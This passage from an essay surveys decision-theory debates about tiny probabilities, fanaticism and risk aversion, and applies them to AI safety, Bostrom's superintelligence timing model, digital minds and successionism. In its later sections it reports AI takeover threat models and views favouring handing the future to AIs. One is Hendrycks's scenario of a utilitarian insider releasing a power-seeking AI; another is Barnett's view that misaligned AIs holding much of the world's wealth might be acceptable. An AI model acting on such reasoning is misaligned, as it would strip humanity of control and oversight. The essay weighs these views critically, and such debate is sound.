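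If only people alive now count, the same proportional cut in extinction risk is worth more when the risk is higher. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth saves an expected 160 million of the eight billion people now alive, while cutting a 2% risk by a tenth saves 16 million. These figures don't depend on whether humanity would have died out a century later.

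## Tiny probabilities and the rule of maximising expected value

Anyone who always picks the option with the highest expected value must agree with Adelstein that a large enough future outweighs any doubt about reaching it. The same rule can require them to give their wallet to a stranger. Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this problem in a 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and admitted that he had no satisfactory answer. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, the stranger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

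Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for a wallet holding ten livres, which would buy Pascal the equivalent of one happy day. The mugger offers to bring back ten times the money tomorrow, then 2,000 times. Pascal refuses, because a stranger is much less likely to deliver a large sum than a small one. So the mugger claims to have magic powers that can produce any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger will keep his word, at one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days, which gives an expected value of

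10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶ = 100 happy days

for the price of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and hands over the wallet.

Pascal was sensible to refuse the money, and the same reasoning would justify refusing the magic if his credence in the offer fell at least as fast as the promise grew. But the mugger can name any number he likes, and Pascal would need a reason to lower his credence that much each time. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues the story with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates. That is good advice when the numbers come from someone who wants his wallet, but it doesn't remove the problem, because an honest allowance for error leaves some chance that the offer is genuine, and a large enough promise makes up for any chance above zero.

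Fanaticism is the general principle at work here:

**For any value *v* and any probability ε above zero, there is a value *V* so large that a chance ε of getting *V* is better than getting *v* for certain.**

People who maximise expected value must accept fanaticism if they think value has no upper limit. They must prefer a tiny probability ε of gaining some value *V* to a certain gain of *v* whenever *V* is greater than *v*/ε, because the gamble then has the higher expected value. Total utilitarians think value has no upper limit, since for them each extra happy life adds as much as the last. Greaves and MacAskill count the charge of fanaticism among the strongest objections to strong longtermism, according to an EA Forum summary of a paper by the philosopher Hayden Wilkinson. One of Greaves and MacAskill's replies cites Wilkinson's paper and suggests that perhaps we should be fanatical.

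### The devil's 50,000 offers

Calling fanaticism absurd isn't enough to escape the problem. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine that you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket with a 99.9% chance of giving you ten years. You accept, and he keeps making similar offers, each of which multiplies the prize by 10 and the chance of winning by 0.999.

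| Swaps accepted | Years of happy life if you win | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90% |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 50% |
| 6,905 | 10⁶⁹⁰⁵ | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 2 in 10²² |

Each swap multiplies your expected years of life by 9.99, and turning down any one of them would seem overcautious, but if you take them all, you will almost certainly die tonight.

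You could accept that each ticket is better than the one before and still deny that the last is better than the first. That means giving up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. If you also prefer the first ticket to the last, you would pay a little for each swap, then pay again to get your first ticket back, and end up with the same ticket and less money. Beckstead and Thomas don't favour rejecting transitivity, though they think their paradox is a fair reason to take that option more seriously.

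You could refuse one of the swaps, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. This commits you to a general rule that for any drop in probability, however small, there is some point at which no bigger prize would make up for it. The usual justification is that value has a ceiling, so once a prize is close to it, a bigger one adds almost nothing.

A ceiling on value has strange results even when the odds are ordinary. Suppose 10 billion years of happy life would bring you very close to the ceiling, and you must choose between two coin tosses. The first gives you those 10 billion years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives you 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. You would have to choose the first, to avoid a 50% chance of one more second of misery. A ceiling on the world's total value also makes what we should do depend on events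 we can't affect. If enough good things happened long ago in distant galaxies, rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty today would have only trivial value.

Putting a ceiling on value doesn't get rid of long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost sure that the past was wonderful too, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was wonderful, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add little value. The citizens might therefore have to prefer a policy that helps a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true, to one that helps everybody alive if it is false.

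The other option is to accept all 50,000 swaps, and therefore fanaticism. This creates a problem in the St Petersburg gamble, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and saves 2 lives if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. A fanatic must accept that some gamble of this kind is better than every result it can produce, so however many lives it saved, she would rather give up that result and play again.

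Infinite values make the problem worse. If a tiny chance of a vast finite good beats any sure thing, so does the same chance of an infinite good. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that fanatics should spend their time looking for tiny differences in the probability of infinite value, since nobody can be certain that it is impossible to achieve. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants of ours who could build a magnificent utopia but put nearly all their resources into research on achieving infinite value. They never stop, even though they become more certain every year that the research will fail.

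They add that people who reject fanaticism may not be able to avoid it. Many philosophers think we should handle uncertainty about ethics by maximising expected utility, as we might with uncertainty about the weather. On that approach, someone who gives a small credence to a theory with no upper limit on value must make fanatical choices, because the theory's enormous values are still enormous after being multiplied by that credence. This may be a better argument against treating moral uncertainty that way than for fanaticism.

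### Wilkinson's defence and Russell's doubts

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse implications than accepting it. His main example is a donor with $2,000, enough to save one person from malaria for certain. The donor could instead fund research on computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future and might sustain happy minds forever. Wilkinson admits that he finds it counterintuitive to choose the research when its chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, but concludes that the donor should choose it.

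He distrusts the intuition because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as on evidence with a rate of 1 in a million. In another, some people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These are mistakes, but they involve probabilities far larger than the mugger's, so they don't show that people are wrong to ignore a chance of one in 10 quadrillion.

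Wilkinson's strongest argument uses stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value, and more likely to reach some. Almost everyone who studies decisions agrees that we should prefer the dominant option.

Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a vast number, and she doesn't think the long shot is better. She then remembers that the world's total value includes everything that happened in the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know little. Neither option can change those events, but her uncertainty about them can change how the options compare. Say her estimate follows a Cauchy distribution, which has very long tails, with a 50% chance that the truth lies within a million lives' worth of the middle of the distribution.

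Saving one life brings the world up to the total in the middle of her range only if the world would otherwise have fallen short by less than one life, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. The long shot does so if the bet pays off and the world would otherwise have fallen short by any amount. The chance of falling short is one half, so the probability of both is 5 in 10 million. The long shot also does better for every other total, so it stochastically dominates, and the donor must now prefer it.

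If she spent years studying the Indus Valley and learned exactly what happened there, her uncertainty would disappear and she would no longer think the long shot was better. She knows before she starts that this would be true whatever she discovered. Yet until she does the research, she has to choose the long shot. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, shows that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that if nothing you could learn would make one option better than another, it isn't better now. Suppose you hold a ticket for a St Petersburg gamble and a friend holds one for a separate gamble with slightly larger prizes. Your friend's ticket is clearly better. But whatever finite prize it pays, a fanatic would prefer your unplayed ticket to that prize. So the fanatic also violates the principle,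 and Wilkinson can't use it to support fanaticism.

Beckstead and Thomas argue that what happens in distant galaxies shouldn't affect which option is better here. Russell makes a similar objection to this argument by comparing three lotteries. Lottery W is a St Petersburg gamble that creates 2, 4, 8 or more happy lives. Lotteries X and Y depend on W's result and on one extra coin flip.

| | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
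|---|---|---|
| W | W | W |
| X | 1 life | Twice W, minus 1 |
| Y | Twice W, minus 1 | 1 life |
| X and Y together | Twice W | Twice W |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of 3, a 1/8 chance of 7, and so on. W has the same chances of creating 2, 4 and 8 lives, so W is better than X, and for the same reason better than Y. If distant events make no difference, then W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there. But the bottom row shows that the two combinations always create the same number of lives. Someone who cares only about that number must therefore accept that distant events sometimes matter.

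Restricting both principles to simple cases saves them, and the restricted versions still support fanaticism with a few further assumptions. Russell can't find a good reason to accept the restricted versions without the general ones. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, and thinks every consistent view is very strange. That seems the right attitude for now. Fanatics could once say that their view at least followed from elegant principles, but Russell's results remove most of that advantage.

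### Ignoring the smallest probabilities

In 1714 the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested treating very small probabilities as zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton, a recent defender of the idea, calls it Nicolausian discounting. His main reason, as Wilkinson reports it, is that you only live once. Maximising expected value is a good policy for someone who can repeat a bet until the results average out, but nobody lives long enough for the mugger's bet to do so. A person who took a bet at the mugger's odds every second for 80 years would have less than one chance in a million of winning even once.

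Wilkinson replies that morality is about how the world goes, and that the world's people together make far more choices than any one person does. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, also thinks we should consider a long series of decisions, and argues that all but the most risk-averse people would then prefer to maximise expected value every time. This argument is persuasive for odds of one in a thousand, or even one in a million when millions of people face separate risks. It is much less persuasive for the mugger, because even if all eight billion people paid him, and each payment had a separate chance of working, the chance that any of them worked would still be below one in a million.

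The simplest version of discounting ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. This fails in a lottery with a billion tickets, where each particular result may fall below the threshold but we can't ignore them all. Whether we ignore an outcome also depends on how finely we describe it. "An AI catastrophe this century" might have a probability of 5%, while each detailed story of how it happens has a probability of less than one in a million. According to an EA Forum summary of one of her papers, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that it is unclear what this "Naive Discounting" implies for an argument about low risks.

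Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with "tail discounting", which ignores only the best and worst results whose combined probability falls below the threshold, except to break ties. But if the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10⁸⁰ lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life. And a chance of 1.1 in 100,000 can still outweigh any sure thing if the prize is large enough. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that every precise version of the rule leads either to choices as fanatical as those it was meant to prevent or to circular preferences, even if the threshold varies with the context.

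Discounting is also dangerous when small risks add up, which makes it a bad rule for safety engineering. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, points out that people who ignore unlikely possibilities become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Suppose someone ignores anything below one in a million and gets a cent each time she accepts a one-in-two-million chance of death. If she judges each offer separately, she will accept two million of them, for a total of $20,000 and a 63% chance of death.

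Still, discounting tiny probabilities may weaken the case for longtermism less than its critics hope. In an interview published as *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen says that someone who rounds tiny probabilities down to zero should still be a longtermist. That is plausible as long as the risk of catastrophe, the chance of reducing it and the chance of a long future are all well above the threshold. But such a person would still reject Adelstein's calculations with futures that have one chance in a trillion.

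### Requiring only stochastic dominance

Christian Tarsney has proposed a more modest rule that requires people to choose a stochastically dominant option when there is one and leaves them free otherwise. Considered alone, neither saving one life for sure nor taking a long shot at saving trillions dominates the other. The sure option is more likely to save at least one person and the long shot is more likely to save a million, so the rule allows either.

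Wilkinson's argument about the Indus Valley uses mathematics from Tarsney, who applies it to the real universe. We are extremely uncertain how many other planets have inhabitants and how their lives go. Tarsney argues that this uncertainty is great enough for many long shots with odds of one in a billion or better, and probably some with much worse odds, to dominate a modest guaranteed benefit. So a person who rejects expected value altogether may still have to take some bets that look fanatical.

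This could be the most useful result in the debate for people who work on existential risk, since it gives them a reason to act on odds of one in a million without committing them to act on any odds, however small. But it makes a donor's duties depend on her beliefs about aliens. Russell also calls Tarsney's rejection of fanaticism "half-hearted", because even when the odds are too long for dominance to apply, paying the mugger is still no worse than refusing.

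### Risk aversion and the case for hastening extinction

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than have an even chance of saving nine or eleven. The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows for this. In her theory, the value of a gamble is the value of its worst possible outcome plus the value of each successive improvement, multiplied by a risk function *r*(*p*) instead of the probability *p* of doing at least that well. A cautious person's function might be *p*², so that a 50% chance of an improvement counts as only 25%.

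Squaring the probability doesn't stop the mugger. Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ becomes 10⁻³², so the mugger only has to promise more than 10³² happy days. Beckstead and Thomas show that the same problem arises with any function that gives some weight to every probability above zero, unless utility has a ceiling.

Risk aversion also matters to longtermists because, as Pettigrew (2022) observes in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, preventing extinction makes a long miserable future more likely as well as a long happy one. In an example with invented numbers, a happy future is worth 100, extinction 0, and a miserable future −500. If humanity survives, the chance of the happy future is 85%. The donor squares probabilities as described above.

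| Risk of extinction | Chance of happy future | Chance of miserable future | Expected value | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 68.85% | 12.15% | 8.1 | −66.7 |
| 20% | 68% | 12% | 8.0 | −66.6 |
| 21% | 67.15% | 11.85% | 7.9 | −66.4 |

Someone who maximises expected value should try to lower the risk of extinction from 20% to 19%, while the risk-averse donor should try to raise it to 21%. In a later paper, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew argues that if the longtermist argument is right to judge acts by their consequences, we should use a decision theory that is sensitive to risk, and that such theories sometimes recommend hastening human extinction. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the argument's ethics, but takes no position on what we should conclude.

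The result depends heavily on the numbers. If the miserable future were only as bad as the happy one is good (−100 instead of −500), the same cautious donor would work to prevent extinction. A donor who fears a miserable future can also try to make it less likely without causing extinction, for example by working to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

Pettigrew also considers whether donors who don't mind risk should defer to the more cautious of the people their choices affect. Critics dispute that we owe other people this deference. They add that a choice about extinction determines who will exist, so there is no fixed group of future people whose caution we could respect.

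These are good replies to the practical advice, but they don't answer Pettigrew's criticism of the longtermist case. That case treats survival as good on average and then multiplies. People who give extra weight to the worst outcomes need to know how likely the miserable futures are and how bad they would be, and nobody has good estimates of either. If only people alive today count, this problem is much smaller, because extinction would kill all of them and most don't expect their lives to be miserable.

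### Whether AI safety depends on such bets

In arguments about AI safety, "tiny probability" can refer to either the chance that AI causes a catastrophe or the chance that one person's work prevents one. The second is tiny by anyone's estimate, even if a catastrophe is quite likely.

Suppose 10,000 people work on AI safety and together reduce the risk from 10% to 9%. On average, each of them reduces it by one in a million. With eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 lives saved per worker in expectation, although each worker can be almost sure that her own work will make no difference. A new recruit would probably achieve less than the average, because the others have already taken the most useful jobs. Someone who gives $10,000 a year to malaria nets for 40 years saves about 100 people, if saving a life costs $4,000.

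A person who ignores every chance below one in 100,000 would not take part. If all 10,000 people reasoned this way, the risk would remain at 10%, and they would fail to save an expected 80 million lives. When many people work on the same problem, it makes more sense to ask what they can achieve together and whether each is doing a reasonable part. In this example, they have a 1% chance of preventing a catastrophe together, which is too high to count as a Pascal's mugging.

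People act on similar odds all the time. Suppose one vote has a one-in-10-million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would make 300 million people $100 better off each. The vote is then worth $3,000 to the public in expectation. On the earlier estimate of car deaths, an American has about a one-in-four-million chance of dying on the road on any given day, and still puts on a seatbelt. An engineer may spend a career making a type of reactor slightly less likely to melt down, even though it probably never would have. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, argues that it is hard to find a view about small probabilities that rules out the main longtermist projects without also ruling out seatbelts, voting and safer reactors. The EA Forum article likewise compares work on such causes to voting.

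The comparison with seatbelts is imperfect because seatbelts, like the road-safety programme described earlier, are certain to save many lives every year. The 10,000 researchers are all working on what may be a single event, and there is a 99% chance that together they prevent nothing. Monton's point that we only live once therefore applies to the whole field as well as to each researcher. Voting is a closer comparison because an election is also a single event, but its odds are usually less lopsided, and the losers can try again in a few years.

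How much this matters depends on how likely a catastrophe is. In the next table, the 10,000 people always avert a tenth of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. The last column uses Greaves and MacAskill's most cautious estimate of the number of future lives, 10¹⁴.

| Risk of AI catastrophe | Chance that the whole field averts one | Chance that one person does | Living people saved per person | Future lives saved per person |
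|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 80 | 1 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion | 0.08 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 5 million | 1 in 50 million | 1 in 500 billion | 0.016 | 200 |
| 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 10 quadrillion | 1 in 10²⁰ | Almost none | Almost none |

If the risk of an AI catastrophe is 10%, it is wrong to call the case for AI safety a Pascal's mugging. The field has a reasonable chance of preventing a disaster, and the work is worthwhile even if future people are not counted. If the risk is about 0.1%, a safety career saves roughly as many living people in expectation as donating to malaria nets would. The whole field then has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing a disaster, and engineers take probabilities that small seriously when many lives are at stake.

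Below that, the case increasingly depends on future people, and at one in a million the charge of fanaticism is fair. At that probability, a career in AI safety saves less than a tenth of a living person in expectation, the whole field has one chance in 10 million of averting a catastrophe, and the work looks better than bed nets only because of the size of the future. There is no sharp line between 0.1% and one in a million where the charge becomes fair. Nearly all the reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave estimates above that range, so they can support AI safety without being fanatics. Thorstad's estimate was one in five million, so he could support it on expected-value grounds only by accepting the kind of bet the mugger offers.

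In the bottom row of the table, the whole field has the same odds that Pascal gave the mugger. At those odds, even 10¹⁴ future lives wouldn't be enough to justify the work, though Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ would be. Because every view about such bets is so controversial, Kokotajlo calls it naive to insist that preventing extinction should come first even if the chance of success is one in a quadrillion.

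A longtermist who believes the risk is 10% can still rely on tiny probabilities if her case depends on a huge future that is very unlikely to come about. Much of the expected value in Tarsney's models comes from unlikely futures in which humanity settles the stars. Expected-value reasoning about such futures can also justify trivial acts. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. If the future holds 10²⁴ lives and there is one chance in 10²⁰ that buying the pint prevents extinction, the pint saves 10,000 lives in expectation. A safety researcher can consistently refuse to buy it and continue her work, provided her reason for the work is a substantial risk that she and her colleagues have a real chance of reducing.

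## How the same reasoning can favour faster AI or human replacement

At first sight, a vast potential future is a reason to hurry. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom supposed that our local supercluster has 10¹³ stars, each able to support about ten billion people. If those people live a century each, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for every second it delays settling the supercluster. Bringing settlement forward by one second would then do far more good than any ordinary charity.

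Bostrom nevertheless put safety before speed, because galaxies last for billions of years and people today can change the date of settlement by a few decades at most. If the future lasts a little over a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth more than 10 million years of delay. A total utilitarian should therefore accept almost any delay that makes survival more likely.

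This reasoning depends on counting people who don't exist yet. On a person-affecting view, settling the galaxy benefits only people who live to enjoy it, and the people alive today are growing older. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that someone with this view would have to balance the risk of a catastrophe against the risk of dying of old age before the galaxy is settled, and he quantified that tradeoff in 2026.

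### The best launch date for people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The operation may kill the patient, but without it the disease will. About 170,000 people already die every day. He counts only people who already exist and assumes they have 40 years left on average. He supposes that an aligned superintelligence could cure ageing and hold everyone's yearly chance of death at about 0.07%, the rate for a healthy 20-year-old today. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

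If launching superintelligence now has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. People could also wait while safety research lowers the risk. In Bostrom's model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting. If the risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, another year's wait lowers the risk by two percentage points, which roughly balances the deaths. If the risk is 50%, the same year lowers it by five points, so waiting is clearly better. More exactly, people should wait as long as the risk is above

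**(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)**

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, and *r* is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a tenth a year). The table gives this threshold and the best delay for four starting risks.

| Yearly cut in the risk | Launch once the risk falls to | Delay if it starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
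| None | 97% | None | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The acceptable risk therefore depends heavily on how quickly research makes AI safer. Someone who expects fast progress should wait for the risk to become low, since that will happen soon. If they expect almost no progress, they should launch even at a risk that would horrify most people, because waiting would barely reduce it.

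The very high limits on acceptable risk also depend on valuing a year of life in 3000 as much as next year. If people value each year of their own lives 3% less than the year before, the 1,400 years are worth about 33 and the 40 years about 18. The highest risk worth taking, if waiting would bring no safety progress, then falls from 97% to 44%. Bostrom also allows for people who value extra centuries less than their next few decades. This kind of risk aversion modestly lengthens the best delay, whereas Pettigrew's example of risk aversion favoured extinction.

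In a more detailed version, safety research speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can study the real system. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20%, and research cuts it by a tenth a year until AGI arrives. The best plan is then to pause for about four months after it arrives and then launch. If people could also control the pace beforehand, the best plan would be to skip the five-year wait and pause for 1.3 years with the finished system. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

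Bostrom says the models don't by themselves support any particular policy. He warns that a pause could come too early and make people unwilling to pause again, drive the work into military programmes and less cooperative countries, or become permanent. He also says he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics.

### Doubts about the timing model

Bostrom assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which makes waiting look worse than it is. That rate gives the right average lifespan, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8% of the population a year, since most people alive today will die decades from now. With the lower rate, and if research removes a tenth of the risk each year, launching becomes better than waiting once the risk falls to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best delay grows from eight months to about 11 years, or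 somewhat less because the death rate rises as people age.

Bostrom points out that the right launch date also differs from person to person. At the same rate of progress, an 85-year-old with a one-in-ten chance of dying each year gains from waiting another year only if the risk is above 48%, while a healthy 30-year-old with a one-in-1,000 chance gains at any risk above 0.3%. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because the old, sick and poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

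In comments on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that people also want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end. Another critic said that, by the same analysis, every earlier generation should have gambled humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that it is useful to work out what one moral view implies before combining it with others. That is reasonable, but most people who care mainly about the living also care whether humanity continues, so the model describes the interests of few people.

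Average life expectancy can also rise when most people die. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk to be read as the share of people killed instead of the chance that everyone dies. On that reading, the simplest model implies that it would be an improvement if 97% of people died and the other 3% lived for 1,400 years, because the average would rise from 40 years to 42. Bostrom has replied that the simple model only identifies when life expectancy rises, and that it leaves out fairness and the diminishing value of extra years.

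The mathematician Olle Häggström, who admires Bostrom's earlier work on AI risk, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) guesses that most ordinary people would refuse a life of 1,000 years if it came with even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030. He complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but wants a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches superintelligence.

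An earlier paper by Häggström, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept for the benefits of advanced AI. Aaronson puts his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model, because the risks accumulate. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. Bostrom's model avoids this problem only by assuming that superintelligence is launched once.

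### Minds that use resources better than people

Total utilitarians have a strong reason not to rush, but their view also raises the question of who should inherit the future. The larger of Bostrom's 2003 estimates, 10²⁹ lives lost per second, counts minds that run on computers. His definition of existential risk in that paper refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life", which need not be human.

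In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider how digital minds might live alongside people. They call a being a "super-beneficiary" if it gets far more wellbeing from the same resources than any human can. Digital minds might qualify because their hardware could run much faster than a brain. "Super-beneficiary" is a more neutral term for the "utility monster" in an old objection to utilitarianism, a creature that enjoys everything so much that, on the utilitarian view, everyone else should give it all they have.

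Copying digital minds could also take very few resources. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds'* points out that this is a separate advantage. A billion digital minds might together have a stronger claim to resources than a million people, even if each enjoys life no more than a person does. The distinction matters because someone who believes that no single being deserves everything still has to decide how much numbers should count.

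According to the September 2026 essay *Suicidal Compassion* in AI Frontiers, Shulman and Bostrom describe a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of resources and humans keep 0.01%. People could still do very well, because if digital minds made the economy a million times larger, a 0.01% share would be a hundred times everything humanity has today. *Summary of 'Sharing the World With Digital Minds'* explains that the split also takes almost nothing from the digital minds, so both sides might accept it.

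### Hendrycks's warning about utilitarians

Dan Hendrycks, who wrote the essay and directs the Center for AI Safety, thinks the 0.01% share shows how little human survival would matter to a total utilitarian. If value is proportional to resources and AIs use them at least as well as people do, humanity's share contributes at most one ten-thousandth of the total value. A total utilitarian who was sure of this should refuse any safeguard for humans that lowered the chance of the blissful AI future by more than about one part in 10,000.

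Hendrycks argues that if voters decided to limit AIs' power and keep people in charge of society, a utilitarian employee at an AI company might regard that as a permanent loss of happiness on a cosmic scale and release an AI system able to take control. He calls utilitarians' influence an insider threat, and wants the government to block it once AI research no longer depends on their talent. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, likewise thinks that effective altruism is too open to handing the future to AI.

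Some people say openly that AIs should succeed humans, a view called successionism. The computer scientist Rich Sutton has said that "we should not resist succession", and that human extinction would be acceptable if people were holding the universe back. Hendrycks groups Sutton with the accelerationists, who value intelligence and complexity more than happiness and often appeal to evolution. Hendrycks considers utilitarians the greater danger because their view sounds kind, and because Critch's rough estimates suggest that more AI professionals would accept human extinction on moral grounds than on evolutionary ones.

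Some people who would give AIs power are not successionists. Hendrycks quotes Adelstein, who favours handing control to "philosophically reflective AIs" because they may be better at ethics than people. Hendrycks also cites Tom Davidson, a researcher who has argued that takeover by a human might be worse than takeover by AI, but acknowledges that Davidson was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

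### What utilitarians can say in reply

Even someone who wants happy AIs to fill the universe has a reason to solve alignment. A misaligned AI would pursue whatever goals its training happened to give it, which might not include the wellbeing of humans or AIs. This is a good reply to anyone who would welcome whatever superintelligence comes first, but it doesn't address Hendrycks's main fear that people will succeed in giving an AI utilitarian goals.

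A better utilitarian reason to protect humans is that nobody knows whether AIs can feel anything or, if they can, whether their lives would be miserable. If humans stay in control, they can study the question and create happy digital minds later. If the future lasts a billion years, a thousand years of study would take a millionth of it. By the reasoning of *Astronomical Waste*, that delay is a tiny loss compared with ending up with a universe full of machines that feel nothing.

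This reply works only if people would eventually act on what they learned. A utilitarian who expects humans to keep power forever and never allow digital minds to flourish could still prefer to risk an AI takeover. But they should worry about being wrong, because a takeover would probably be much harder to reverse than a human decision.

Hendrycks's critics also deny that an unwelcome conclusion refutes impartiality. They argue that slave owners also disliked the impartial conclusion that they should free their slaves. The comparison shows that people can be badly wrong about whose interests count, but not that they are wrong to resist their own extinction, since slave owners lost only an unjust power over others. Accepting that AIs' happiness matters also doesn't give an employee the right to decide the question for everyone else.

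### Eigenism

Hendrycks proposes a different ethical theory. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, begins from the idea that an agent's identity is a pattern of information, such as memories, relationships and traits, which others can share to some degree. An agent *u* should try to maximise

**S_u = Σ *c*_u(*i*) × *w*(*i*)**

where *w*(*i*) is the wellbeing of individual *i*, and *c*_u(*i*) is the degree to which that individual carries the agent's pattern. An egoist gives herself a *c* of 1 and everyone else 0, while a utilitarian gives everyone 1. Hendrycks thinks the right weights lie in between, so that a parent cares most about her own child but still cares about strangers.

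To calculate *c*, he divides the pattern into pieces and splits the credit for each piece among everyone who carries it, so a private memory counts for much more than common knowledge. If an AI makes a thousand identical copies of itself, each gets a thousandth of the credit, and deleting 999 of them destroys nothing unique. Adding a huge population of barely happy strangers doesn't outweigh an existing community, because the newcomers mostly take a share of the existing concern.

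In *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, Adelstein attacks both features. Under Hendrycks' theory, if someone makes a thousand identical copies of a person being tortured, who all suffer in the same way, each copy gets a thousandth of the weight, so the total is no worse than before. If everyone is miserable, creating slightly less miserable people counts as an improvement, because they draw concern away from those who are worse off.

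Adelstein also denies that similarity is what matters. A stranger who shares your favourite colour doesn't deserve more help for that reason. A parent who must choose between her own child and a stranger's child shouldn't save whichever is more like her. Hendrycks illustrates how the weights might work with figures that make a person matter to herself about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger does. Any theory that produced weights close to these would let someone value one pleasant meal above feeding a whole country.

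Eigenism may not protect humanity from AIs, either. An AI that follows the formula would usually care more about similar AIs than about people. Hendrycks proposes building AIs that share long histories with particular people, so that those people's wellbeing becomes part of the AIs' own interest. That might help those people, but it would protect strangers to the AI much less. Anyone who opposes replacing humanity can instead rely on more familiar ideas, such as people's rights not to be killed and to have a say in what happens to them.

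### Barnett's case against slowing AI

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded an AI company, opposes slowing AI. He cares about people alive today and is impartial towards AIs. He still considers himself an effective altruist because he believes in using evidence, prioritising larger problems, and taking animals' interests seriously. He reports that a prominent member of the movement called him a "sellout and traitor" for starting the company.

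Barnett gives substantial weight to people who already exist, and thinks that curing ageing and other benefits of AI matter about as much as the danger of extinction. But he wouldn't cure ageing if that raised the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which is less than half the risk that Bostrom's simplest model allows. He also expects governments to regulate AI too heavily even without a push from effective altruists.

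He expects misaligned AIs to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people, because trade benefits both sides, and he doubts that they would seize power. He also thinks they would probably be conscious and share many human ideas, so it is arbitrary to insist that human values always prevail over theirs. If he is right, a future in which misaligned AIs hold much of the world's wealth might not be a catastrophe.

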